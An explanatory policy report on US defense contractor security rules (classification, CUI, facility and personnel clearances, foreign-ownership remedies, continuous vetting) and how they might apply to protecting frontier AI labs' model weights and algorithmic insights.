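# Defense Contractor Security Rules as a Model for Protecting Frontier AI Labs

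## What defense contractors guard and what AI labs guard

Private companies design and build most American weapons, and the work requires them to hold information that the US government wants to keep from other countries. A company that needs classified information must first obtain a facility clearance, the government's decision that the company is eligible for access. The employees who will see the information need personnel clearances, the equivalent decision about a person. For sensitive information that is not classified, defense contractors must secure their computers according to NIST SP 800-171, a list of requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Defense uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check that contractors follow its cybersecurity rules.

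Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have considered defense contractor security rules as a possible model for frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose models are among the most capable of their time. They are concerned that a foreign state could steal a leading model or the knowledge of how to build one. But the defense rules were developed to protect a different kind of property, which complicates nearly every proposal to extend them to AI labs.

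### Classified information, CUI and federal contract information

The government guards classified information most closely. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official with classification authority may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence sources and scientific matters related to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The severity of that damage determines the marking: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Militaries classify facts such as the distance at which a new radar can detect a stealth aircraft, because an enemy who knew it could plan flights around the radar.

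Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is a wider and vaguer class. Before the government created it in 2010, agencies often used their own markings for sensitive but unclassified documents and handled them inconsistently. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the regulation that replaced these separate practices, covers information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control. An example is an engineering drawing that the Air Force sends to a machine shop so the shop can make a landing-gear part.

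A foreign air force would learn little from one such drawing, but much more from a few thousand. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most companies with facility clearances, describes CUI in its fact sheet *What is CUI?* (2022) as "the path of least resistance for adversaries", because it is protected by fewer controls than classified information. It is also unclear in practice what counts as CUI. Contractors have complained to the Pentagon that agencies mark it inconsistently, as SC Media reported in *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

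Federal contract information is more ordinary. The standard contract clause, *52.204-21 Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems* (2021), defines it as information "not intended for public release" that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. An unpublished schedule for delivering desks to an Army base would qualify. The definition excludes simple transactional details and anything the government has put on a public website.

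The cybersecurity rules get stricter as the information gets more sensitive. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024), federal contract information requires 15 basic safeguards. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) requires the 110 in NIST SP 800-171, and some CUI requires a further set. The department counts more than 220,000 companies that handle either kind of information. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the department expected roughly 80,000 companies to need an outside audit because they handle CUI.

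### The contract as the legal lever

The government imposes such duties for defense information mainly through contracts, though it could impose them on whole industries by statute, as it does with safety at nuclear plants. It lends a company government information, or pays the company to produce information for it, and the contract sets the terms. The CUI regulation directly binds only federal agencies, which write its requirements into their contracts, grants or licenses with private firms. Pentagon contracts usually do this through a clause called DFARS 252.204-7012 (DFARS 7012), which requires the contractor to follow NIST SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents.

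This arrangement held when the Pentagon suspended its plan for mandatory outside audits, one way of checking compliance, in July 2026. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), reminded companies that they "remain contractually obligated" to safeguard defense information under DFARS 7012.

The weak point of the three systems is coverage, because they place no obligations on a firm that has no contract or similar agreement of this kind, however valuable its secrets are. Other laws may still bind such a firm, including export controls and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which has its own rules for nuclear weapons data. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They point out that a scheme based on federal purchasing would apply only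 to AI developers that choose to work with the government, and that very strict terms might drive developers away. Congress would have to pass a law to cover every developer of high-risk models, and that option would probably cost the industry most.

Even when a lab sells to the Pentagon, its security duties cover the government's information and the computers that hold it. The Department of Defense lets a company meet a CMMC level for its entire network or only for an enclave, a separate part of the network that holds the protected information. A lab could therefore keep a military customer's data and the copy of the model that processes it in a well-defended enclave, and leave every other copy of the model outside.

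### Model weights

The most valuable file in a frontier lab holds a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, explains that the weights are an attractive target because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, the model's structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

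Model weights attract states because they can be used immediately. An intelligence service that had them could run the model on its own machines, for instance to look for flaws in another country's software. The developer could not monitor or block this use, or take the model back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

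Weights are still easier to guard than most of what a lab knows. They take up terabytes, so a defender has a reasonable chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to transfer them. Most people who use a model never need to read its weights, because they can query it through an interface that returns only the answers. A lab can therefore keep the weights on servers and off laptops. RAND calls for this at the second of its five security levels for AI labs, which range from resisting amateurs (SL1) to resisting the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5).

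### Algorithmic insights

The know-how behind the models is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way of cleaning training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training.

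Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Developers meanwhile increased the computing power they used to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, the two trends raised effective computing power more than tenfold a year.

A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips can use better algorithms to get more out of the chips it has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models rivaled leading American models on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power and budget. This example is not evidence that DeepSeek stole algorithms. The cost comparison is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its final training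 run left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Stolen weights give a state a model it can use at once, while stolen insights help it build its own models, possibly for several generations. If a rival had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, the rival could have made every later model of its own more useful. Such an advantage may last only weeks if others make the same discovery. Applying an insight also takes chips, data and engineers, so insights are worth most to a state that already has a strong AI industry. A state without one would get more from the weights.

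Insights are hard to protect because people carry them. They sit in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of staff, and some of the most important are short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study lists 44 methods of attack, including six specific to insights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing an employee out in conversation. Participants worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates as well as staff who talk too much. These are the judgments of 20 experts, not a count of real thefts. Their reasoning is still hard to fault, because a departing engineer remembers insights even if the lab stops files from leaving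 its servers.

Defense requirements for computer security, such as NIST SP 800-171, are mostly relevant to protecting a lab's model weights. Clearances control who may learn what, so they are mostly relevant to its insights.

### Whose property it is

Unlike a defense contractor, which guards the government's information, an AI lab guards its own. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The regulation on controlled unclassified information (CUI) expressly excludes information that a private firm keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or the firm created or holds it for one. Weights that a lab trains with its own money for commercial customers are therefore neither classified information nor CUI. The answer could differ for a special version if the government paid for it or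 supplied secret data to train it.

Ownership also determines who judges the risk. Government officials tell a contractor what information is sensitive and for how long. A lab judges the sensitivity of its own models, and nothing in the three systems prohibits it from publishing the weights, as some developers do. A lab also pays for security out of its own revenue while competing with labs that may spend less, whereas a contractor can often recover part of the cost in what it charges the government.

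Contractors and labs also differ in how they use what they guard. A contractor can keep a classified design on a computer with no outside connection, in a locked room, and still deliver the aircraft, but a lab earns money from its weights only while customers are using them. RAND notes that frontier models must be online for their common uses, typically through an application programming interface (the channel by which customers' software sends requests), and that this limits how far a commercial lab can isolate them.

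Protecting insights would intrude further on ordinary work. For the highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on the protected insights. The experts they consulted largely agreed that such measures would be costly but necessary for strong protection, though they disagreed about whether the security was worth it for a given organization.

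### Main dates

- 1993: President George H. W. Bush creates the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), a common set of rules for companies that hold classified information.
- 2010: President Obama signs Executive Order 13556 on November 4, creating the CUI program.
- 2018: Pentagon contractors that hold CUI must now have NIST SP 800-171 in place, after a deadline of December 31, 2017. Federal agencies also begin a reform that replaces periodic reinvestigations of cleared people with continuous vetting, which means automated checks of records.
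- 2019: The Pentagon establishes CMMC, which later meets complaints about its complexity and its cost to small businesses, as SC Media reported in *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).
- 2024: RAND publishes *Securing AI Model Weights*, with its five security levels for AI labs. The Pentagon issues the final rule that sets up the CMMC program.
- November 2025: The first phase of CMMC begins, in which companies mostly assess themselves.
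- July 2026: On July 13 the Pentagon suspends the second phase, which would have brought in mandatory outside audits from November 10, 2026.

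## Facility clearances since 1993

Until the 1990s, federal agencies set their own rules for companies that held their classified information. A contractor that worked for two agencies might need two kinds of safe for documents with the same marking. An estimated 21 agencies imposed such rules, which raised the price of what the government bought, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). In April 1990, President George H. W. Bush asked his National Security Council to explore a single program for all agencies. Executive Order 12829 created that program, the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), in January 1993.

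The Secretary of Defense runs the program and issues its rulebook, the NISPOM. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, monitors the whole program, and four other agencies keep authority over particular kinds of secrets, such as nuclear weapons data. In practice, most companies deal with the Pentagon's DCSA. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that DCSA also serves 35 agencies outside the Pentagon and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

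In December 2020 the Department of Defense published the NISPOM as a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, which took effect the following February. One purpose was to apply uniformly nationwide a newer requirement that cleared contractor employees report foreign travel, foreign contacts and other events that could affect their clearances. Firms under the NISPOM must protect classified information about as well as the executive branch does.

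### How a company gets a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. The current rules, in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), require a federal contracting office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company. For example, if the Army hires a software firm for a radar project that involves Secret information, the Army's contracting office sends DCSA a request, often called a sponsorship letter, explaining that the firm needs access for a legitimate government purpose. The Army can sponsor bidders earlier if they need Secret information to prepare their offers, but otherwise DCSA processes only the winner.

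Sponsors and companies often get the paperwork wrong. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 clearance packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to December 2025 figures cited in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a blog post from a job board for cleared workers. DCSA has drafted a handbook for newcomers that should reduce the rework. It described the draft in March 2026 to the program's advisory committee of government and industry representatives, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

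The contract has to specify what is classified, so the contracting office attaches a contract security classification specification, which at the Pentagon is DD Form 254. This form identifies the specific information that needs protection and lists the guides that set its classification. For the radar project, it might mark the detection range as Secret and leave the layout of the operator's screen unclassified. The contracting office can also add security requirements beyond those in the NISPOM.

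The firm signs a security agreement with DCSA, promising to follow the NISPOM and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The firm also completes Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about its foreign ties. One question covers any agreements with foreign persons. Industry representatives told the advisory committee that this question is so broad that companies spend months collecting details of irrelevant commercial arrangements, and asked DCSA to narrow it.

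Three of the firm's officials need personnel clearances at the same level as its facility clearance. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility and cannot delegate accountability for it. The facility security officer directs the security measures, and the insider threat program senior official runs the program for detecting employees who might misuse their access. The last two officials must be US citizens and employees of the firm. In a small firm, one person can hold more than one of the three posts.

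DCSA also looks at majority owners, directors and anyone else who could influence the firm's management or its classified work. It can require these people to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. The board must then affirm that the excluded people are not in a position to harm the firm's performance of classified contracts.

Once DCSA has this information, it decides whether the firm is eligible. The firm must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful business conduct. It must not be under so much foreign control that a clearance would conflict with the national interest. DCSA can also refuse a firm it judges an unacceptable risk. A clearance lasts until DCSA ends it, for instance because the firm no longer has work that requires access.

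A company needs a separate approval, in addition to its facility clearance, to keep classified documents in its offices. According to GAO, about 8,000 of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities that DCSA oversees hold no classified material on site. Their employees see it at government offices or at other contractors' sites.

Companies struggle to plan around the process because DCSA publishes no processing time. Jones quotes the agency as "unable to provide a timeline." The managers' personnel clearances can account for much of the wait. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers. The agency can grant an interim facility clearance in the meantime, but companies have no right to one.

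### Foreign owners and what they give up

DCSA considers a company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest could direct its decisions in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. This power can come from shares, a contract or a say in who sits on the board, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it. DCSA weighs factors such as the size of the foreign stake, the sensitivity of the information, any ownership by a foreign government and any record of espionage against American targets.

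Some foreign influence does not come from ownership. A company that depends on a foreign lender or customer may be able to fix the problem by ending the loan, finding other income or separating its classified business from the rest. The NISPOM sets out five main remedies for foreign ownership, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | Situation | What the foreign owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
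| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat. | Any access to classified information without authorization. It keeps its shares and votes. |
| Security control agreement | Americans control the company, but the owner has a right to a seat on the board. | Some privacy in the boardroom: at least one cleared American from outside the company must join the board. The owner keeps its seat. |
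| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company. | A majority on the board. It keeps some seats and a direct voice in the business. |
| Proxy agreement | The owner has to stay out of management. | Its votes, which go to cleared US citizens whom the government approves. It keeps legal title to its shares. |
| Voting trust | The owner has to stay out of management. | Its votes and legal title to its shares, which go to cleared US citizens who act as trustees. It keeps the financial benefit. |

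Even under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner can keep a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. The proxy holders or trustees make the other decisions. They must be disinterested people with no previous involvement with the company or its owner, and the company must be viable as a business without the owner.

A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust can compete for any classified contract, because its foreign owner no longer manages it. Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps a say in the company, but the government must generally determine that access is consistent with national security interests before the company can see Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data or other especially sensitive categories. The 2020 regulation carried out a law that dropped this step for certain subsidiaries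 of companies from close allies.

All of these arrangements except the board resolution require the board to have a permanent security committee, normally made up of the board's cleared members. The company also needs a plan to control what employees and visitors who are not US citizens can see. DCSA may require the company to separate its networks and email servers from its parent's, and the two companies generally cannot share an address. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year to check whether the arrangement is working.

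These rules also apply when ownership changes later. A cleared company must notify DCSA and propose a remedy when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer. If it will not agree to an acceptable remedy, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, and it can continue its existing ones only if the government customer agrees. DCSA revokes the clearance altogether if no remedy can remove the danger.

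### Duties after clearance

A cleared company must run an insider threat program, which gathers and combines information that might reveal an employee who could do harm, deliberately or by mistake. Every cleared employee receives yearly training on how foreign adversaries recruit insiders and which warning signs to report.

The company must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. It reports other matters to DCSA, including damaging information about cleared employees, changes in ownership and attempts by outsiders to draw information out of its staff. These reports help the government see what foreign collectors want. In DCSA's 2023 review of suspicious contacts, the top targets were electronics, software, and command and communications technology. Nearly two-thirds of the reports involved collectors from the Near East or from East Asia and the Pacific.

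If classified information may have leaked, the company must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss or suspected compromise, the company must report it promptly, and its final report must name the person responsible and describe any discipline. Defense contractors must also immediately report a cyber incident on a classified computer system and hand over a sample of any malicious software they have isolated.

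A contractor cannot process classified information on a computer system until a government official has authorized the system. DCSA oversees about 4,550 such systems and takes an average of 64 days to authorize one, within its 90-day limit, according to ISOO's March 2026 minutes.

Physical protection starts with approved safes and vaults. Material that is too large for a safe, or that employees use constantly, may need a closed area. DCSA also looks for several layers of defense, such as fences, guard patrols, cameras and alarms. Since January 2026, companies have been able to approve their own open storage areas for classified material if they follow DCSA's procedures. But an industry representative told the advisory committee that accrediting secure facilities still took 12 to 18 months.

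Companies inspect themselves at least once a year, and the senior management official certifies the result to DCSA in writing. DCSA normally reviews facilities every 12 months if they hold classified material or have a FOCI agreement, and every 18 months otherwise. It can schedule a review earlier or later depending on risk. One official can review a small office with no classified material in a day, while a large site may need a team that includes computer specialists.

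Each review ends in one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. DCSA should complete a formal follow-up review within 120 days of a marginal rating and within 30 days of an unsatisfactory one.

### What audits have found

DCSA has too few people to review every facility on schedule. In fiscal year 2023 its rules called for reviews at 9,611 facilities, and it completed 3,618, or 38 percent. That year the agency told its superiors it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, which would be just under half if the number due had stayed the same. These figures come from GAO's April 2026 audit, which also found that the pandemic cut reviews to 49 in fiscal year 2021.

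The budget for this work has grown faster than the number of people who visit companies. DCSA's spending on industrial security rose from $109 million in 2021 to $163 million in 2025, but part of the increase paid for a new computer system. Its field staff grew only from 319 to 329, which is one for every 38 facilities. In 2023 the agency asked for more than 400 additional field staff. By September 2025 the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security had not acted on the request. Its officials said DCSA had not supplied enough data or shown that policy required the extra staff.

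Late reviews probably leave more weaknesses in place. DCSA officials told GAO they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed. The agency was seeking more staff, so its estimate deserves some caution. But it fits what GAO heard from the field, where participants in 10 of 12 focus groups associated long gaps between reviews with greater risk.

DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. Contractors reported most of them, and most involved classified information that had ended up on an unclassified computer system. DCSA had closed about 70 percent by September, after an average of 67 days. It was also tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information. Of these, 58 percent involved security procedures, training or decisions about who may have access,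 and only 11 percent involved computer security. GAO did not publish how many facilities received each rating, so it is unclear how many companies are doing well.

Insider threat programs are weak at many companies, according to participants in half of GAO's focus groups. One official who asked a five-person firm about its program was told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." Participants in half of the groups also complained about careless self-inspections. These matter more when DCSA's own inspections are late, because a company's self-inspection may be the only one it gets for long periods.

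DCSA has tried to save its field staff for the riskiest sites. In 2019 it set up a center to oversee facilities that hold no classified material. As of June 2025, the center handled about 5,000 of them with 11 government employees and 47 contractors. All 12 focus groups criticized the center for having too few staff and responding slowly to companies. DCSA still plans to review 800 to 1,200 of these facilities remotely in fiscal year 2026, up from 100 the year before, although participants in eight of the groups stressed that site visits were critical for finding problems.

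The agency's main database is also a problem. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve an update to a company's records, such as a change of ownership, and that a company can submit only one change at a time. Requiring companies to report a new foreign owner promptly is less useful if the report then waits for approval. DCSA expects to finish a replacement database in fiscal year 2028 at a cost of about $163 million.

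None of these figures measures how much classified information foreign states have stolen from cleared companies, or how much more they would have taken without the program. The figures are therefore not enough to judge whether the NISP works better than other security regimes. Mitch and colleagues compared the NISP with six other regimes for RAND, but evaluated effectiveness only where they could. They declined to recommend any of the seven as a "best practice" to copy, because some features may result from political bargaining rather than deliberate design.

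The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to decide formally what to do about the staff shortage. It has considered giving the military services more of the work and allowing longer gaps between reviews at some facilities. Longer gaps would raise the share of reviews that DCSA completes on time even if the number of visits did not increase.

Other changes would make the program easier for companies. The Pentagon is working through more than 170 recommendations from Caputo and Doodson's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), a study by the nonprofit MITRE. A Pentagon official told the advisory committee that shared classified facilities and networks could resolve up to 70 percent of the issues. Congress has already authorized a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities use a provider's systems for Secret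 and Top Secret work instead of building their own.

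## Vetting people, from periodic checks to continuous vetting

DCSA handles most personnel and facility clearances. It conducts about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), and makes 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

### How a person gets a clearance

Applicants for a clearance must be US citizens and have a sponsor, either a federal agency or a cleared contractor with a job that requires access. They fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests.

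The government has used the SF-86 and two similar forms for over 30 years and is now replacing them with a simpler one. The change has barely begun. Agencies collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the vetting reform.

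Investigators then check what the applicant wrote. For a Secret clearance, they rely mostly on records, such as police and credit files. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbors.

An official called an adjudicator makes the decision. All agencies use the same criteria, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The 13 guidelines cover:

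- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. The adjudicator weighs them together under what SEAD 4 calls the "whole-person concept", considering factors such as how serious and recent the conduct was and the person's age at the time. Unlike in a criminal trial, any doubt counts against the applicant.

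Because a full decision takes months, DCSA can grant an interim clearance after a quick look at the form, the applicant's fingerprints and a few databases. It can withdraw that clearance if the investigation turns up a problem. Across the government, about 80 percent of people who go through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data. It also includes people whose jobs involve no secrets.

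Even a final clearance only makes a person eligible for access. To see a particular document, the person must also need it for work. Some intelligence gets extra protection because it could reveal a source or collection method. This is called sensitive compartmented information, and access requires an investigation at the Top Secret level, separate approval from the responsible agency and another nondisclosure agreement. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. Under SEAD 4, they cannot reject someone because of the machine's readings unless they also have other significant information.

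### An engineer with foreign relatives and past drug use

Suppose a radar company hires a software engineer who needs a Secret clearance. She is 29, was born in Brazil, became a US citizen at 20 and still has a Brazilian passport. Her parents are retired teachers in São Paulo, and she calls them every week. She took ecstasy at two music festivals, most recently three years ago.

The weekly calls matter under the foreign influence guideline. The adjudicator considers whether anyone could use the engineer's parents to put pressure on her, and whether their country is known to target Americans for secrets. Two retired teachers in Brazil would probably cause little concern, especially if she has long been settled in the United States. If her father worked at a Chinese weapons institute, she could lose the clearance over the same calls even though she had done nothing wrong, because the guideline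 deals with how vulnerable a person is.

Her second passport does not in itself disqualify her, but it would become a problem if she hid it or failed to use her American passport when entering or leaving the United States.

Any illegal drug use can count against an applicant, but SEAD 4 sets no fixed waiting period. The adjudicator would consider how long ago she took the drug, how often, and whether she is likely to do it again. She could help her case by signing a statement that she will abstain and that any future use is grounds for revoking her clearance. Having taken the drug twice three years ago would probably not disqualify her unless she said she planned to keep using it.

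Lying about the drug use would be riskier than the drug use itself. If she left the festivals off her form and an investigator heard about them from a friend, the adjudicator could treat the omission as deliberate concealment, a separate concern under the personal conduct guideline. Correcting the form before anyone confronted her would help her case.

The adjudicator can approve her, approve her with a warning, recommend an exception that manages a specific risk, or move to deny her. If the adjudicator moves to deny her, she receives a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

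### The 2015 theft and the reform that followed

Vetting produces large collections of facts about people's weaknesses, which are valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most investigations, discovered two computer breaches. The intruders had reached vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress. American officials blamed China. A recruiter could use the files to find people with debts, an addiction or family abroad.

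The following year, the president told the Pentagon to build safer computer systems for vetting. OPM still ran the investigations and fell behind. It had dropped its largest investigation contractor, USIS, in 2014. GAO added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programs in January 2018, and by that spring OPM had about 725,000 unfinished cases. At the worst point, a Top Secret investigation took an average of 411 days, according to ClearanceJobsBlog's *Background Investigations*.

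In March 2018 the Performance Accountability Council's leaders began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its first phase reduced the backlog, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Part of the reduction came from moving people due for reinvestigation into automated checks, not from faster work. In 2019 President Trump transferred investigations from OPM to the new DCSA, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*. By early 2020 DCSA had 205,000 open cases and was taking an average of 79 days to complete Top Secret investigations.

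The rest of the reform is meant to reduce five levels of investigation to three, make it easier for a cleared person to move between agencies, and replace periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. DCSA stopped accepting orders for periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

The council has moved its planned completion date from fiscal year 2026 to the end of fiscal year 2028. Doubleday's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* reports that a GAO survey of 45 agencies and 626 contractors found some improvement but little enthusiasm.

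### What continuous vetting searches and finds

Under the old system, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. If someone's trouble began at a random point between two investigations and nobody reported it, the government would learn of it an average of two and a half years late for Top Secret clearances and five years late for Secret ones.

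Continuous vetting automatically checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while a person is eligible, as described on DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* page. It also uses Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies agencies in near real time when an enrolled person is arrested, according to ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026).

When the software finds something above a set threshold, such as a misdemeanor arrest in the past five years, it alerts a DCSA analyst. The analyst confirms that the alert concerns the right person and contains new information, according to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a post on a job board for cleared workers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2020) stated that agencies may use such results only as leads. Investigators therefore gather the facts,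 and an adjudicator applies the same 13 guidelines as before. DCSA may close the case, work with the person to fix the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

The Pentagon had put all its clearance holders under continuous vetting by October 2021. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DCSA had enrolled about 948,000 contractor employees by September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. ClearanceJobs, covering the same meeting, gives 984,000, so one of them probably swapped digits. Either figure puts the total DCSA monitors at nearly four million people. The government also plans to enroll workers in less sensitive jobs, and by June 2026 it had enrolled 78 percent of its whole target population.

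The evidence for how much earlier continuous vetting finds problems is mostly anecdotal. In 2021 DCSA's director described an employee with an arrest warrant for attempted murder, whom the system flagged five and a half years before the next reinvestigation. In another case, an alert about a possible link to a terrorist group arrived three days after the employee was enrolled, when the next reinvestigation might have been eight years away. Both cases appear in Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). These are real gains, but the agency picked the cases to promote the program, and someone might have reported the problems before the next reinvestigation, so it is unclear how much sooner a typical alert finds a problem.

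Most alerts concern smaller matters. The Department of Homeland Security rated 92 percent of its recent alerts as low-risk and 2 percent as high-risk. Across the government, alerts that needed review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. Some alerts require DCSA to open a further investigation, and the number of these cases it had open tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

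In September 2026, a security executive at the contractor ManTech told the government's industrial security advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions or programs. She asked DCSA to provide expected processing times and give a larger role to company security officers, who usually know how to reach the person an alert concerns. DCSA has had trouble reaching some of these people, partly because they have changed jobs.

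An alert is also of little use if an agency leaves the person in place. An inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). Homeland Security officials disputed the finding and called it "simply incorrect" to suggest that these employees had gone years without appropriate vetting.

### Processing times

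Investigations have become much faster. By the end of March 2026 DCSA was completing the fastest 90 percent of its initial investigations in an average of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret. The last time both were close to that fast was in 2012, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Applicants from industry still wait more than half a year, because the decision now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA gave these averages for contractors' initial clearances in September 2026:

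| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Nine months earlier, the totals were 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). But DCSA excluded the slowest tenth of cases from those figures and now counts every case, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real.

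Government-wide averages are lower. From January to March 2026, the fastest 90 percent of cases averaged 148 days from start to finish at the level that includes Top Secret, and 85 days at the level that includes Secret. The targets are 75 and 40 days. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that these averages include a very large number of military recruits, so they are a poor guide to a contractor's likely wait.

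Older clearance figures are unreliable. GAO examined 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the processing-time figures, 86 percent were inaccurate, and much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials told GAO they had corrected the main error for data from fiscal year 2025 onward. The government-wide Top Secret average fell from 206 days in early 2025 to 148 a year later, and this fall is therefore better supported than any comparison with earlier years.

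The improvement may not last. DCSA's pending cases fell from 259,000 in late 2024 to about 100,000 in early 2026, but then rose again, to 121,000 for the quarter ending in June according to the council's main report and to more than 152,000 according to its supplement. Both documents attribute the rise partly to follow-up on alerts from continuous vetting, which replaced reinvestigations but now creates some of the same kind of work.

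Automation could help with vetting decisions. By June 2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies were using a DCSA service that automatically approves cases with few or no concerns. DCSA is also using AI for what an official called "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

### The NBIS computer system

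Much of the reform depends on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that the Pentagon began developing in 2016 after the OPM theft and expected to finish in 2019. DCSA took over the project in 2020, promised initial capabilities by the end of fiscal year 2023, missed that date too, and paused the work in early 2024. DCSA has since given up on building everything from scratch and is modernizing the old systems and moving their data to the cloud.

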